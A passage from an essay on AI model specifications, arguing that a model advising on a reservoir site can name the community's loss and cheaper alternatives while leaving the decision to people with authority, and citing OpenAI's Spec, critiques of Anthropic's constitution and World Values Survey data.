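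A developer can respond by training the model to identify who would lose and to include compensation in its recommendation. Some comparisons should keep the total cost the same and change only who bears it, to find out how much this matters to people. Counting votes instead of dollars also stops rich households from outweighing poor ones. These measures don't fully answer the objection, because money may not make up for land that a community has used for generations, and the community may value the land's existence more than any distant household does. In such a case the model should present the conflict and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it.

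Finally, nobody elected the developers. OpenAI argues that training models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The revised Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". Shany makes a related criticism of Anthropic's approach in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objecting that the constitution addresses Claude first and underplays its effects on individuals and humanity. Public consultation helps only a little, since a thousand Americans can't give a mandate for a model used all over the world. Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents by their values, and 58 per cent fell on the "survival" side, which puts economic and physical security first.

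But a developer can't avoid the choice by doing nothing. A model that never mentions the valley gives its loss no weight, and the public gave no mandate for that either. The objection is also much weaker against informing people than against overruling them. The Spec tells the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", and the destruction of a valley is one. OpenAI's guidance suggests how to do this without preaching. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and starting the answer by demanding an ethical justification counts as a violation. Similarly, a model can give the official the cheapest site she asked for, add a sentence on what the reservoir would destroy, and name the next cheapest site with its extra cost.
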